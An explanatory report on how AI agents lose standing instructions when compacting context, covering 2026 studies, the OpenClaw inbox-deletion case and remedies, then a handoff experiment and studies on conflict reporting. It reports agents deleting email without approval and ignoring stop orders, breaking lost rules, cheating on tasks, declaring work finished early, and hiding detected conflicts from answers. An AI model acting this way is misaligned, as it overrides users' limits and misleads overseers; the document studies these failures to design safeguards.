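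When an AI agent summarises its own work, usually nobody signs off the summary or even reads it. This handoff has no person on either side. In 2026, several research groups measured how often standing instructions go missing from these summaries.

### How compaction works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent's window holds the user's instructions, the model's own messages and the contents of every file, email or web page the agent has opened. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that most coding agents compact this text when the window is 90 to 95% full. The usual procedure has four steps:

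1. The software sends the model the whole working text and asks for a summary.
2. The model writes one.
3. The software removes the old text from the window and puts the summary in its place.
4. The model continues the task from the summary.

In the invented case of the patient who fell, an agent that summarises its own work would be like Ben if he wrote his summary at 22:45, forgot the evening and then started the night shift himself. Carla could at least have phoned Ben to ask why he withheld the dose, but the agent cannot ask its earlier self.

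Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes what Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps when it summarises its own work. It preserves design decisions, unresolved bugs and details of the code, and discards repetitive output from its tools. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. A standing instruction is often such a detail. For example, "don't delete anything" doesn't affect the work until the agent is about to delete something.

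The loss may also be permanent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that software can recover the removed messages only if it has stored them elsewhere.

### Engineers with no memory of the last shift

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, compares a long task to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had agents build a complete web application over many sessions and saw two common failures, even with compaction. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context space halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, some agents saw that much of the application worked and declared the job finished.

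Anthropic's remedy was to have agents leave written records. In the first session, an agent creates a list of features to build and a progress file where each agent logs what it has done. For one test application, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first. The project also uses Git, a program that records changes to files. In each later session, the agent makes limited progress, leaves the code in working order and updates the records.

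According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build with AI, the agent starts each new session by reading the progress file. Anthropic's team wrote the feature list in a rigid data format because its models were less likely to overwrite that than ordinary text. An agent can still delete entries, however.

These files address both failures, because an agent that reads "187 features still failing" is unlikely to conclude that the work is done. They help less with limits on how the agent may work. Anthropic's published sample entry has fields for a feature's description, its test steps and whether it passes. If a user says "leave the login page alone" halfway through a session, the instruction reaches the next session only if the agent writes it down.

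In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic compared compaction with a full reset, in which a fresh agent starts from a structured handoff document. The older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, and resets fixed this. But they also made each run slower and more expensive, and left the new agent entirely dependent on the handoff document. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer dropped the resets and went back to automatic compaction. The engineer based that decision on how well the agents built software, which later studies found to be a poor guide to whether agents keep their instructions.

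### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction involves Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. She was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. Her instruction was to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 23 February 2026 she posted that the agent had quickly deleted messages from her inbox.

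Willison also describes Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would move almost everything older than 15 February to the trash. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

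Yue says that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If she is right, that trial could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window.

Other accounts do not establish much more than this. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened. Reports also differ on the damage:

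| Source | What happened to the emails |
|---|---|
| Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* | The agent deleted the entire inbox |
| OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary | The agent deleted hundreds of emails |
| AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), based on one press report | The agent attempted to delete emails |

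According to Gizmodo, Yue's screenshots end with the agent acknowledging that it remembered the approval rule and had "violated" it, which fits badly with her explanation that it had lost the rule. But Yue's complaints were also in the text by then, so the apology is weak evidence of what was in the model's context window when it started deleting. The summary from the compaction would be much better evidence, but the screenshots that Willison describes, which show the chat and the commands, don't include it.

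Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, since she sent them while it was deleting. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her longer messages may not have triggered it, and the safeguard is of little use to people who don't know the exact word.

Yue blamed herself. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying the weeks of success had made her overconfident. The same article says OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had already described the tool as unfinished.

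Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asks whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation is responsible when an agent fails. The researcher Kate Crawford, who discussed Yue's case at the gathering, used the term "accountability laundering" for companies' habit of blaming the algorithm. She wants audits that trace an agent's work from end to end.

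Under the rule that each party answers for what it could have prevented, Yue should answer for giving an unfinished tool the power to delete her real email. But she had stated a limit plainly and had no warning that it might stop applying. If compaction removed the limit, only the software's designers could have made it last, or at least had the agent tell her it was now working from a summary.

### Repeating the case with 460 emails

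In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Yue's explanation was plausible. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and an almost identical instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, and used the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. When the text passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar. The user never approved a deletion.

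| Out of 100 sessions | Agent deleted email |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 |
| After compaction | 30 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the rule | 13 |

The summary left out the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%). It also deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. These percentages are rough because the sessions came from only 20 different summaries, each of which the researchers continued in five ways.

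This makes Yue's account more believable, though it can't confirm what happened on her computer, where OpenClaw may have used a different model. The last row of the table may matter more in practice. Keeping an instruction in the text makes an agent more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will. Even with the rule in the latest message, the agent sometimes wrote its own version of an approval and acted on it, or asked for confirmation and deleted the email in the same step.

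### How often side constraints survive

The inbox test led to a larger set of tests called ConPACT. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a user's instruction about how to carry out a task that applies until the user changes it or it no longer has a purpose. If the task is to email Sarah, "show me every draft before you send it" is a side constraint. It is a standing instruction, like the doctor's order to hold the blood thinner.

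The researchers wrote 15 constraints, such as never opening files in a confidential folder or always searching the web before answering. They inserted each constraint into 150 long records, 50 each of chats, work with software tools, and online research. In the main test, the constraint came in the user's first message and began "For the rest of this session". After compaction, another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the constraint was still in the summary. A person judged 50 of the same cases without seeing GPT-5.4's answers and agreed with it on all of them.

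On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. That average covers eight ways of shortening text, two of which use no language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Without those two it rises to about 23%, and it conceals enormous variation:

| Who wrote the summary, and with which prompt | Research | Tool use | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 8% | 19% | 1% |
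| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 98% | 88% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-mini worked with longer texts and fewer test cases, so its rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, with the same prompt, it kept nearly every constraint in one setting and lost nearly every one in another. A company that tested it only on research tasks would miss the problem.

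The chat figures probably overstate how often summarisers lose rules. The researchers made each long chat by joining about 128 shorter conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as part of a conversation that had ended long before. But most constraints were also lost in a test without joined conversations. Wang and colleagues found 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

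Rules were slightly more likely to survive summarising when they came late in the text, or when the user marked them as important or repeated them, although the benefit of repetition levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 mentions. Shorter texts helped much more. With only 10,000 tokens to summarise, the better methods kept about 90% of the rules in tool-use sessions. But summarising that early would mean doing it far more often, and the agent could lose a rule each time.

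Wang and colleagues propose using a separate, small language model, rather than the summariser, to preserve instructions. This second model checks each user message for instructions that should outlast the current request and adds them to a list. The software attaches this list to the summary after every compaction. This method kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints in all three settings and took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

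They also tested whether a model would act on the rules, using questions with one obedient answer and one disobedient one. With the summary alone, the model chose the obedient answer about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so 93% to 96% of the time, compared with 59% to 71% when it had the full original text. A model can easily overlook one rule in 100,000 tokens, so a larger context window would not solve the problem by itself.

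The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened. It also ignores doubtful cases. It did worst on rules about what the agent may do, such as asking before it acts, and losing those rules would do the most damage in an inbox. It kept 83% of them in the chats.

### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in longer and more realistic work. They ran four models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in the same coding software. The agents worked for hours on three kinds of task:

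- reproducing the results of machine learning papers
- rebuilding an existing program from scratch without seeing its source code
- training a small language model to do better on a test

The researchers varied how much text the agent could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The limit made no measurable difference to the quality of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on the papers when it had to compact early and often. It scored 0.38 out of 1 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini rarely filled enough of its window to compact, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of compaction.

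They also compared five methods of compaction. The scores below are for reproducing papers, with compaction at 160,000 tokens.

| Method | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | The standard for comparison |
| As above, and the software also clears old output from tools | Little change |
| As above, and the software saves the full history in a file | Little change for Opus and GPT-5.4; Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 |
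| The software removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; no drop for the other two |
| A smaller, cheaper model writes the summary | Little change for Opus; GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and Codex from 0.38 to 0.18 |

None of the alternatives beat the standard method. The study covered few tasks and ran each combination twice, so it could have missed small differences. But these scores would give a company little reason to worry about compaction in the two models with the largest windows.

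In the program-rebuilding task, by contrast, the summaries lost most of the rules over repeated compactions. The first message to the agent set three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. After each compaction, another model checked whether the summary still contained each rule. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction, about two after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

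The losses build up because each summary draws on the one before. Once a rule has dropped out, nothing in the new text can bring it back. Part of the increase may have another cause, though. The OpenAI models compacted much more often than Opus, so they probably account for most of the later summaries, and they lost more rules from the start:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
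|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

These differences suggest that better models could greatly reduce the problem, and newer versions are already out. But even Opus left out at least one rule in 43% of its summaries, and its users would not have seen this in its scores.

### Why the rules go first

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" because almost everything the agent needs to finish the job is in files. If a summary leaves out how a function works, the agent can reread the file. But the rules appear only in the first message, so if the summary leaves one out, the agent can't look it up and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

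They also suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. The rule against using the internet matters only for doing the task in the permitted way, so the model can continue without it, and the work might even be easier.

To see whether the same thing happens when people direct the work, the researchers examined 44 real coding sessions that contained a compaction. A model found 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. The losses depended heavily on the type:

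| Type of constraint | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to build | "Warn the user if the file is too large" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Pause for my review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the settings page" | 36.8% |

Users' prohibitions and working instructions went missing about six times as often as their descriptions of what to build. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample included only 39 working instructions. With a second model as judge, the overall loss rate for the same summaries was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the pattern was the same.

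The 81% and ConPACT's 17% are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were features to build, which the agent needed for its task anyway. ConPACT mostly added rules unrelated to the task, and many of its summaries came from weaker models. For prohibitions given to coding agents today, a loss of about one in three at the first compaction is probably a better estimate than either figure, and the risk grows with each further compaction.

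### Whether agents then break the rules

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it, and Salle and colleagues found that this happened less than one might expect. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke 0.6% of the missing rules before the next compaction, compared with 0.3% of the rules that the summary had kept. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of 24 missing constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. Agents broke missing rules more often in both settings, but the numbers are so small that either difference could be chance.

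Ten of the 12 Opus runs that cheated did so before they first summarised their work, so keeping the rules in the text would not have been enough to stop those ten.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much stronger effect using nine tasks in which an agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full text in the context window, none of the seven models broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. In a direct test on one model, the agent broke the rule in 60% of attempts when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back.

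The two sets of results are compatible. In ordinary work, a forgotten rule often never comes up again, as with half of the missing constraints in the real sessions. When it does come up, its absence can make a large difference. Chen's tests show the effect in such cases but can't show how common they are.

Chen also found that the model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make its agent break more rules without changing the agent itself, and an investigator who examined only the agent would miss the cause.

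Compaction mainly weakened rules specific to an organisation. Violations of rules such as a $100 spending limit rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing someone's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because the models had learned in training to refuse such requests. An agent that refuses an obviously dangerous request late in a long session may still have lost its employer's rules.

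### When a second engineer takes over

The risk is greater when a different person takes over the agent. In an invented example, Priya asks a coding agent at 10:00 to move a company's customer records to a new database. She adds, "Leave the billing records alone until finance closes the month on Friday." By 18:00 the software has compacted the session twice, and the latest summary reads: "Goal: move all customer records. Done: names, addresses, orders. Next: billing."

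Priya's shift ends, and Tom takes over the session. She tells him the agent is about two thirds of the way through. She doesn't mention the instruction about Friday, because she gave it to the agent and assumes the agent still has it. Tom reads the summary, sees a sensible next step and types "continue". The agent starts moving the billing records on Wednesday evening.

If Priya had been doing the work herself, she would have had to tell Tom about the limit, because it would have existed only in her head. Once she had given the limit to the agent, it seemed safe, and she no longer had a reason to mention it. A spoken handoff, which some on-call teams require, would have given her a chance to remember it, but only if Tom had asked about limits as well as progress.

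Tom might ask the agent whether there is anything he should avoid, and it would answer from the summary. OpenClaw's prompt requires a section on constraints, where the model must write "(none)" if the user mentioned none. If the model overlooks Priya's rule, it will write that there are no constraints. Tom would then get a direct but false answer, which could be worse than no answer.

When finance discovers the damage, they will see from the session that Tom typed "continue" and the agent moved the records. This is accurate, but it makes Tom look responsible for breaking a limit he had no practical way of knowing about. Priya set the limit clearly, and the only fair question for her is why she didn't repeat it. At 18:00, neither of them had both knowledge of the limit and control of the agent.

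The company that chose the agent and the developer that designed its compaction were better placed to prevent this. Since the studies of 2026, neither can easily claim that it could not have foreseen the loss of a standing instruction.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to put the rule where compaction won't remove it. Many agents have a system message, a set of fixed instructions that the software keeps when it replaces everything else. When Chen put the rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. The same rules were much less effective as a user's instruction, a note in the agent's memory or the output of a tool. Chen also tried copying the rule back into the text after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests.

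Keeping rules in a protected place takes very little computing, but someone has to decide what belongs there. Company policies are easy to include because a manager can write them before the work begins. Priya's instruction came up in conversation, and she might not have known that the protected place existed or how to use it. Wang and colleagues' list would collect such instructions automatically, but it would miss some.

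A protected list also needs maintenance. Priya's rule should lapse on Friday, and an agent that still obeys it the following week will leave the job unfinished. Wang and colleagues' method adds rules to the list, so a working product would also need a way to withdraw them. Each entry should also include who set the rule and when it ends. Without those details, Tom may delete a rule that looks outdated but still applies, or follow one that has expired.

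A full history in a separate file is of limited use when an agent loses an instruction. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other companies, stores every event of a session outside the context window, and the agent can reread any part of it. Tom or an investigator could use this history to find Priya's exact words. But an agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to search for it, just as Carla had no reason to search the chart for Ana's note.

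### Approval enforced by software

All these remedies rely on the model following the instructions it reads. In the inbox test, the agent could delete email without a person's approval. A stricter design would keep each email until a person approved its deletion, even if the summary had lost all the user's instructions.

This is the better protection for serious and irreversible actions, but it has drawbacks. An agent that asks about 300 emails one at a time saves its user very little work. If it asks once for all 300, the user will probably approve the list without reading it, for the same reasons that doctors miss errors in drafts. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, recommends deciding in advance which tasks an agent may do alone, which need a quick review and which ones only people should do. This would limit the number of requests, but someone has to sort the tasks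 and be accountable for the result.

Software can also enforce only what it can recognise. It can block commands to delete, send or pay, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has checked its sources first or kept its changes small. Instructions like these, about how to work, were among those that agents lost most often in real sessions.

Asking Tom, the second engineer, for approval would protect the billing records only if the request included Priya's instruction: "Priya, 10:00: not until finance closes the month on Friday." Without it, Tom would see a request at 18:05 to move the records, with two buttons. He knows of no reason to refuse, so he would approve it, and the log would show that he had expressly authorised the mistake.

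## An experiment that combines system logs with the worker's own report

In the invented case of the patient who fell, the medication system still showed an active order for the blood thinner, while Ana's note said to hold the drug. Nobody compared the two. An experiment published in August 2026 used software that compares an automatic log with the outgoing worker's written report, fact by fact, and then writes a new report for the incoming worker.

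Because the researchers used a computer game, they knew the true state of every task at the handoff, which nobody can learn from a patient's chart alone.

### Ten minutes on an imaginary ward

Thirteen university students each played for ten minutes on a map loosely modelled on a hospital floor. Five patients were waiting in different rooms, and the student had to bring each one a particular item from one of two storerooms. The patient then asked for information from a named member of staff elsewhere on the floor, and the student had to find that person and bring back the answer. Some patients then made another request. Halfway through, a two-minute memory game interrupted the work.

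Nobody could finish in time, so every student had an unfinished task to hand off for each patient. They had five minutes to write a report for someone who had never seen the game.

Meanwhile, the game kept a log, but the researchers deliberately left gaps in it:

| Information | In the log | Known to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms entered | Yes, with exact times | Yes, usually without times |
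| Items picked up and delivered | Yes | Yes |
| What a patient asked for | No | Yes |
| Directions that a character gave | No | Yes |
| The student's plans | No | Yes |

If a student spoke to a patient called Lily, the log recorded that a conversation had begun but not that Lily wanted the gold medicine. Only the student could report that, and if the student misremembered the medicine as the red one, the log could not be used to correct the mistake.

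### From two accounts to one report

The software combines the two accounts in five steps:

1. It turns both accounts into facts of the same form. Fixed rules convert the log. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first rewrites the student's sentences as standard phrases such as "Oliver is in room 2", and fixed rules convert those. A fact can give a location, a patient's need or a rough direction in which to look.
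2. It matches the facts. With the model's help, it works out whether "someone to the north" is Lily. It then sorts the student's facts into those the log confirms, those only the student reported, and those that conflict with the log.
3. It keeps both versions of any conflicting fact and marks the conflict.
4. It removes outdated facts. If Lily needed a medicine and the log shows that she later received it, the need disappears.
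5. It arranges the remaining facts by room and gives them to the model, which writes a short report on the unfinished work.

Throughout, each fact carries its provenance, a record of whether it came from the log, the student or both.

The fourth step addresses a mistake GPT-4 made in the San Francisco emergency summaries, presenting an earlier plan as the final one. But somebody has to write the rules for what makes a fact outdated. On Ana's ward, a rule that "scan completed" ends "waiting for scan" would sound reasonable but would delete the condition that mattered, because the doctor was waiting for a radiologist to read the scan. The game's types of fact also have no obvious place for an instruction such as "don't give this until someone has read the scan", so a hospital would have to add a type for it.

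### Scoring a report by the searching it saves

A report is useful if the next player doesn't have to rediscover what it contains, so the researchers estimated how much searching each report would spare that player. For every patient, they scored three things separately: where the patient is, what the patient needs, and where to find it. The baseline for each is the effort the next player would spend without a report.

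A correct and exact fact saves the whole baseline cost. A vague location saves a fraction of it:

*P* = 1 − (rooms that fit the description ÷ rooms the player would otherwise search).

Each false fact adds the baseline cost for its kind of fact to a separate misinformation cost, because it may lead the player to the wrong place.

Suppose Lily needs the gold medicine from the south storeroom. The report reads: "Lily is in the west wing and needs medicine. The gold medicine is in the north storeroom." Two of the five patient rooms are in the west wing. The baseline figures below are invented, except for the 30 units that the researchers assigned to finding out a patient's need.

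| What the next player needs to know | Baseline cost | What the report provides | Cost saved | Misinformation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily's room | 60 | Two possible rooms out of five, so *P* = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 | 36 | 0 |
| Her need | 30 | "Medicine", without the colour, which earns half | 15 | 0 |
| Where the medicine is | 20 | The wrong storeroom | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | | 51 | 20 |

The researchers also combined the two costs into a single index, where lower is better. They added the remaining search cost to three times the misinformation cost, because they judged a false lead to be worse than no information. For Lily, that gives 59 + 3 × 20 = 119. A blank page would score 110, so by this measure the report is worse than a blank page, even though most of it is true. Without the tripling, the report would score 79, much better than the blank page.

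The researchers chose the factor of three by hand and drew their main conclusions from the two separate measures. A hospital that scored its summaries would also have to choose a factor, and someone there should have to explain the choice. Depending on the drug, a false instruction can be far more than three times as bad as a missing one, or the reverse.

### Why the human account brought both value and error

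The researchers compared several kinds of report from the same 13 games. In the single-prompt version, the model received both the log and the student's report and wrote the handoff without the matching steps. The figures are medians.

| Report | Search cost saved | Misinformation cost |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 158.87 | 135.67 |
| Log alone, with the structured method | Significantly less than the combined report | 0.0 |
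| Log and student's report, with the structured method | 548.64 | 45.67 |
| Log and student's report, in a single prompt | No significant difference from the combined report | 180.0 |

The combined report saved more than three times as much searching as the students' own reports and contained far less misinformation. It also saved more searching than the log alone, because it could include what patients had asked for.

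But the log alone produced almost no false statements. Most of the false statements in the combined report came from the students, who often misremembered names, places and details of tasks. The software could detect a conflict when a student put Lily in a room that the log contradicted. But it could not check facts that only a person could supply, because it had nothing to compare them with, so when a student wrote down the wrong medicine, it passed the error on.

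Whether the students' reports were worth adding to the log depends on how much their errors matter. On the combined index, where lower is better, the log alone had a median of 274.70, compared with 370.21 for the log and student's report together. With false facts weighted three times as heavily as useful ones, the extra useful facts did not make up for the false ones. The single prompt scored 773.20 and the students' own reports 1,150.51.

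The result also depends on how the researchers built the game. They hid all conversation from the log, which made the students' knowledge more valuable than it might be in a workplace with fuller records. They also guaranteed that every log entry was correct. On Ana's ward, the active order in the medication system was misleading and her note was right, so software that favored the record whenever the two conflicted would have discarded the more useful account.

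The single prompt did badly for a different reason. The researchers inspected the false statements by hand and found that the model had repeated the students' mistakes and added many others that appeared in neither account. The single prompt was about as useful as the structured method but much less reliable.

The researchers also tried the structured method with instructions to report everything. This longer version included a median of 68% of the available facts, compared with 52% in the short one, but didn't reduce searching any further. Most of what the short version left out was finished work. A hospital may still need to report finished work, since a dose that a patient has already received may affect what the next nurse should give.

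### The rerun with GPT-5.6

GPT-4.1 mini is a weak model by 2026 standards. Its training data ends in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026, the structured method no longer had an advantage. The table shows the median combined index, where lower is better.

| Model | Structured method | Single prompt |
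|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 370.21 | 773.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 233.20 | 203.20 |

With Terra, the single prompt saved more searching than any other method and did not add misinformation. The stronger model could evidently compare the two accounts without separate steps for doing so. The gap between 203 and 233 is small and the scores overlap widely across the 13 games, so it is safer to conclude that the single prompt caught up than that it did better.

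In their discussion, the researchers still call it an open question whether a frontier model would match the structured method on misinformation. Their results answer that question for this game, so they must have written the passage before the rerun or forgotten to update it.

They call Terra a frontier model, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as the middle of three versions, "a balanced model for everyday work", and Sol as the flagship. A stronger model might do better still, but it could not recover a request that the student forgot to write down and the log never recorded.

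The structured method may still help organisations that can't use the strongest models. The New York hospital that tested AI handoff notes, for example, had to run a small model on its own computers. In the game, GPT-4.1 mini with the structured method saved about as much searching as Terra with a single prompt. The typical difference was 7.5 units, and the researchers had decided in advance that a difference under 88.4 would be too small to matter. Because they had only 13 games, they present the result as suggesting similar performance rather than proving it. Their comparison of misinformation was inconclusive.

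### Conflicts that the reader never sees

If a good model can produce an equally accurate report from one prompt, the remaining argument for the structured method is that people can inspect it. Suppose a report sends the next player to the wrong storeroom. With the structured method, an investigator can check whether the location came from the student or the log. If it came from neither, the model added it while writing. Depending on the source, the investigator would turn to the student who wrote the wrong storeroom, the programmer whose rule misread the log, or the people who chose the model.

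After a single prompt, an investigator could still search the two original accounts if the organisation had kept them. But where the accounts disagreed, there would be no record of how the software had chosen between them.

This helps after something has gone wrong, but it did not help the reader in the experiment, because the software left its internal provenance and conflict marks out of the final report. The next player would have read "The gold medicine is in the north storeroom" without learning that only the student had reported it. On a ward, a report like that would make it no easier for Carla to question a line.

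The software can't rely on the model to mention a conflict in its prose. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), three fairly small models answered 100 contentious questions using web pages that contradicted each other. About half of the claims in their answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others, but the models didn't acknowledge this. Telling the models to give balanced answers barely changed the result.

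Larger models have a related problem. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that the models had repeatedly answered correctly, this time with a document that supported a wrong answer. Only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict. With Gemini and two freely available models, the conflict often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer.

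This is a conflict between a document and what a model learned in training, rather than between two accounts of a shift. A model's training data doesn't include where Lily is, so the model might handle her case better or worse. But the result shows that a model can detect a disagreement without reporting it. A program that prints its list of conflicts directly would not rely on a model to report them.

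### Whether marks help people catch errors

A printed mark is useful only if readers respond to it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with statements about how people used a shopping website. In the second experiment, 90 people who worked with data rated ten statements, four of which were wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third saw the steps of each calculation in plain form, with any mismatch in red.

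| What people saw | Average rating of wrong statements | Average rating of correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | +1.63 | +1.11 |
| Program code | +0.03 | +2.40 |
| Calculation steps, with mismatches in red | −2.17 | +2.79 |

Participants rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones when they saw no explanation, but could easily tell them apart when they saw the steps and red marks. This is encouraging for handoffs, because the participants did not have to read code or search the data themselves.

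However, the red marks appeared on all four wrong statements and no others, so participants only had to trust them. Real software would miss some conflicts and raise false alarms. In the experiment by Law and colleagues, the explanations also made people more confident in unmarked statements, which would be a drawback if one of those were wrong.

The approach in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) depends less on a perfect checker. In that study, people who saw sources beside a model's answers relied less on the wrong answers and more on the right ones. But a source shows only where a claim came from. If a student misremembers the storeroom, the label "reported by outgoing worker" would be accurate even though the claim is false. A label such as "only the outgoing worker reported this" would be more useful, because the reader would know what to check.

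The researchers who made the game suggest showing conflicts to the outgoing worker before the report is final. For example, the software might show Ben this question: "The blood thinner order is active, but Ana's note says to hold the drug. Which is current?" This would use his knowledge better than having him approve a finished draft, because he knows the answer and the question directs him to the one thing he would otherwise overlook. It would also be fairer to hold him accountable for ignoring a specific question than for failing to notice a missing sentence.

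The question would appear only if someone had written a rule for it. The game's software marks a conflict when two facts can't both be true, such as Lily being in two rooms at once. An active order and a note to hold the drug can coexist, as they did on Ana's ward, so a hospital would have to define that combination as a conflict. It would also have to limit the number of questions, or tired nurses would start dismissing them.

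### The strategy and warnings that earned no credit

On average, 56% of the clauses in the students' reports described current facts about the game, such as where a patient was. Another 35% contained knowledge from experience, including advice on what to do first, warnings about dead ends and explanations of how tasks worked. One student advised the next player to deal with one patient at a time but remember all the medicines, because they would come up again.

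The score gave no credit for advice. A report made up entirely of good advice would have been scored as saving no search cost, even if it spared the next player several wasted trips. The students' low median of 158.87 therefore underestimates how useful their reports were. The structured method also left out most of the advice, because it extracted facts about the state of the game.

The share of advice varied from none to 66%, so the average is a poor guide to any one student. The game was also new to all of them, which probably made tips about how to play seem more important than they would to an experienced nurse. A language model sorted the clauses, but people checked 30% of the reports and mostly agreed with it on which were facts and which were advice.

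Experienced workers pass on this kind of knowledge too. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) reports this in every shift change observed at space shuttle mission control. In one, the outgoing controller explained why the team wanted a leaking power unit turned off during the shuttle's return to Earth. The incoming controller could then defend the recommendation if someone reopened the question on the next shift. The log could show that the unit was leaking and whether it was on, but not what the team thought should happen if the plan changed.

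They did not see the same habit in the nuclear plants or the two dispatch centres, so some handoffs may not need it. But the doctor on Ana's ward gave this kind of instruction, explaining what the next nurse should do depending on a result that had not arrived.

The game's researchers propose a report in two parts. The software would write the first part from facts it could verify, and the second would keep the worker's advice and warnings in their own words, labelled as unverified. This would also make accountability clearer, because the outgoing worker would answer for what they wrote rather than for a model's paraphrase of it. The worker would still have to remember to write the advice down.

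### Nobody took over the game

The researchers calculated what each report should save an imaginary incoming player, but they never gave a report to a real one. A second student might have missed a correct fact, ignored a false one or found Lily by chance on the way to a storeroom, so the scores cannot show whether the reports would have helped anyone finish the tasks faster.

The sample was also small, with 65 reports covering only 13 games in five versions each. GPT-4.1 mini extracted the facts from every report, and fixed rules then scored them. The model may have found facts more easily in the software's tidy lists than in the students' free prose, which would have lowered the students' scores. The researchers think the gap is too large for this to explain, and people who repeated part of the extraction agreed with the model fairly well.

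Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, did observe what happened after a handoff, but to another AI model rather than a person. They gave GPT-5.4 the unfinished work from 739 invented tasks, such as a customer's order that an earlier model had partly handled. An older model, GPT-4.1, had written the handoff either as prose or as a structured list of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

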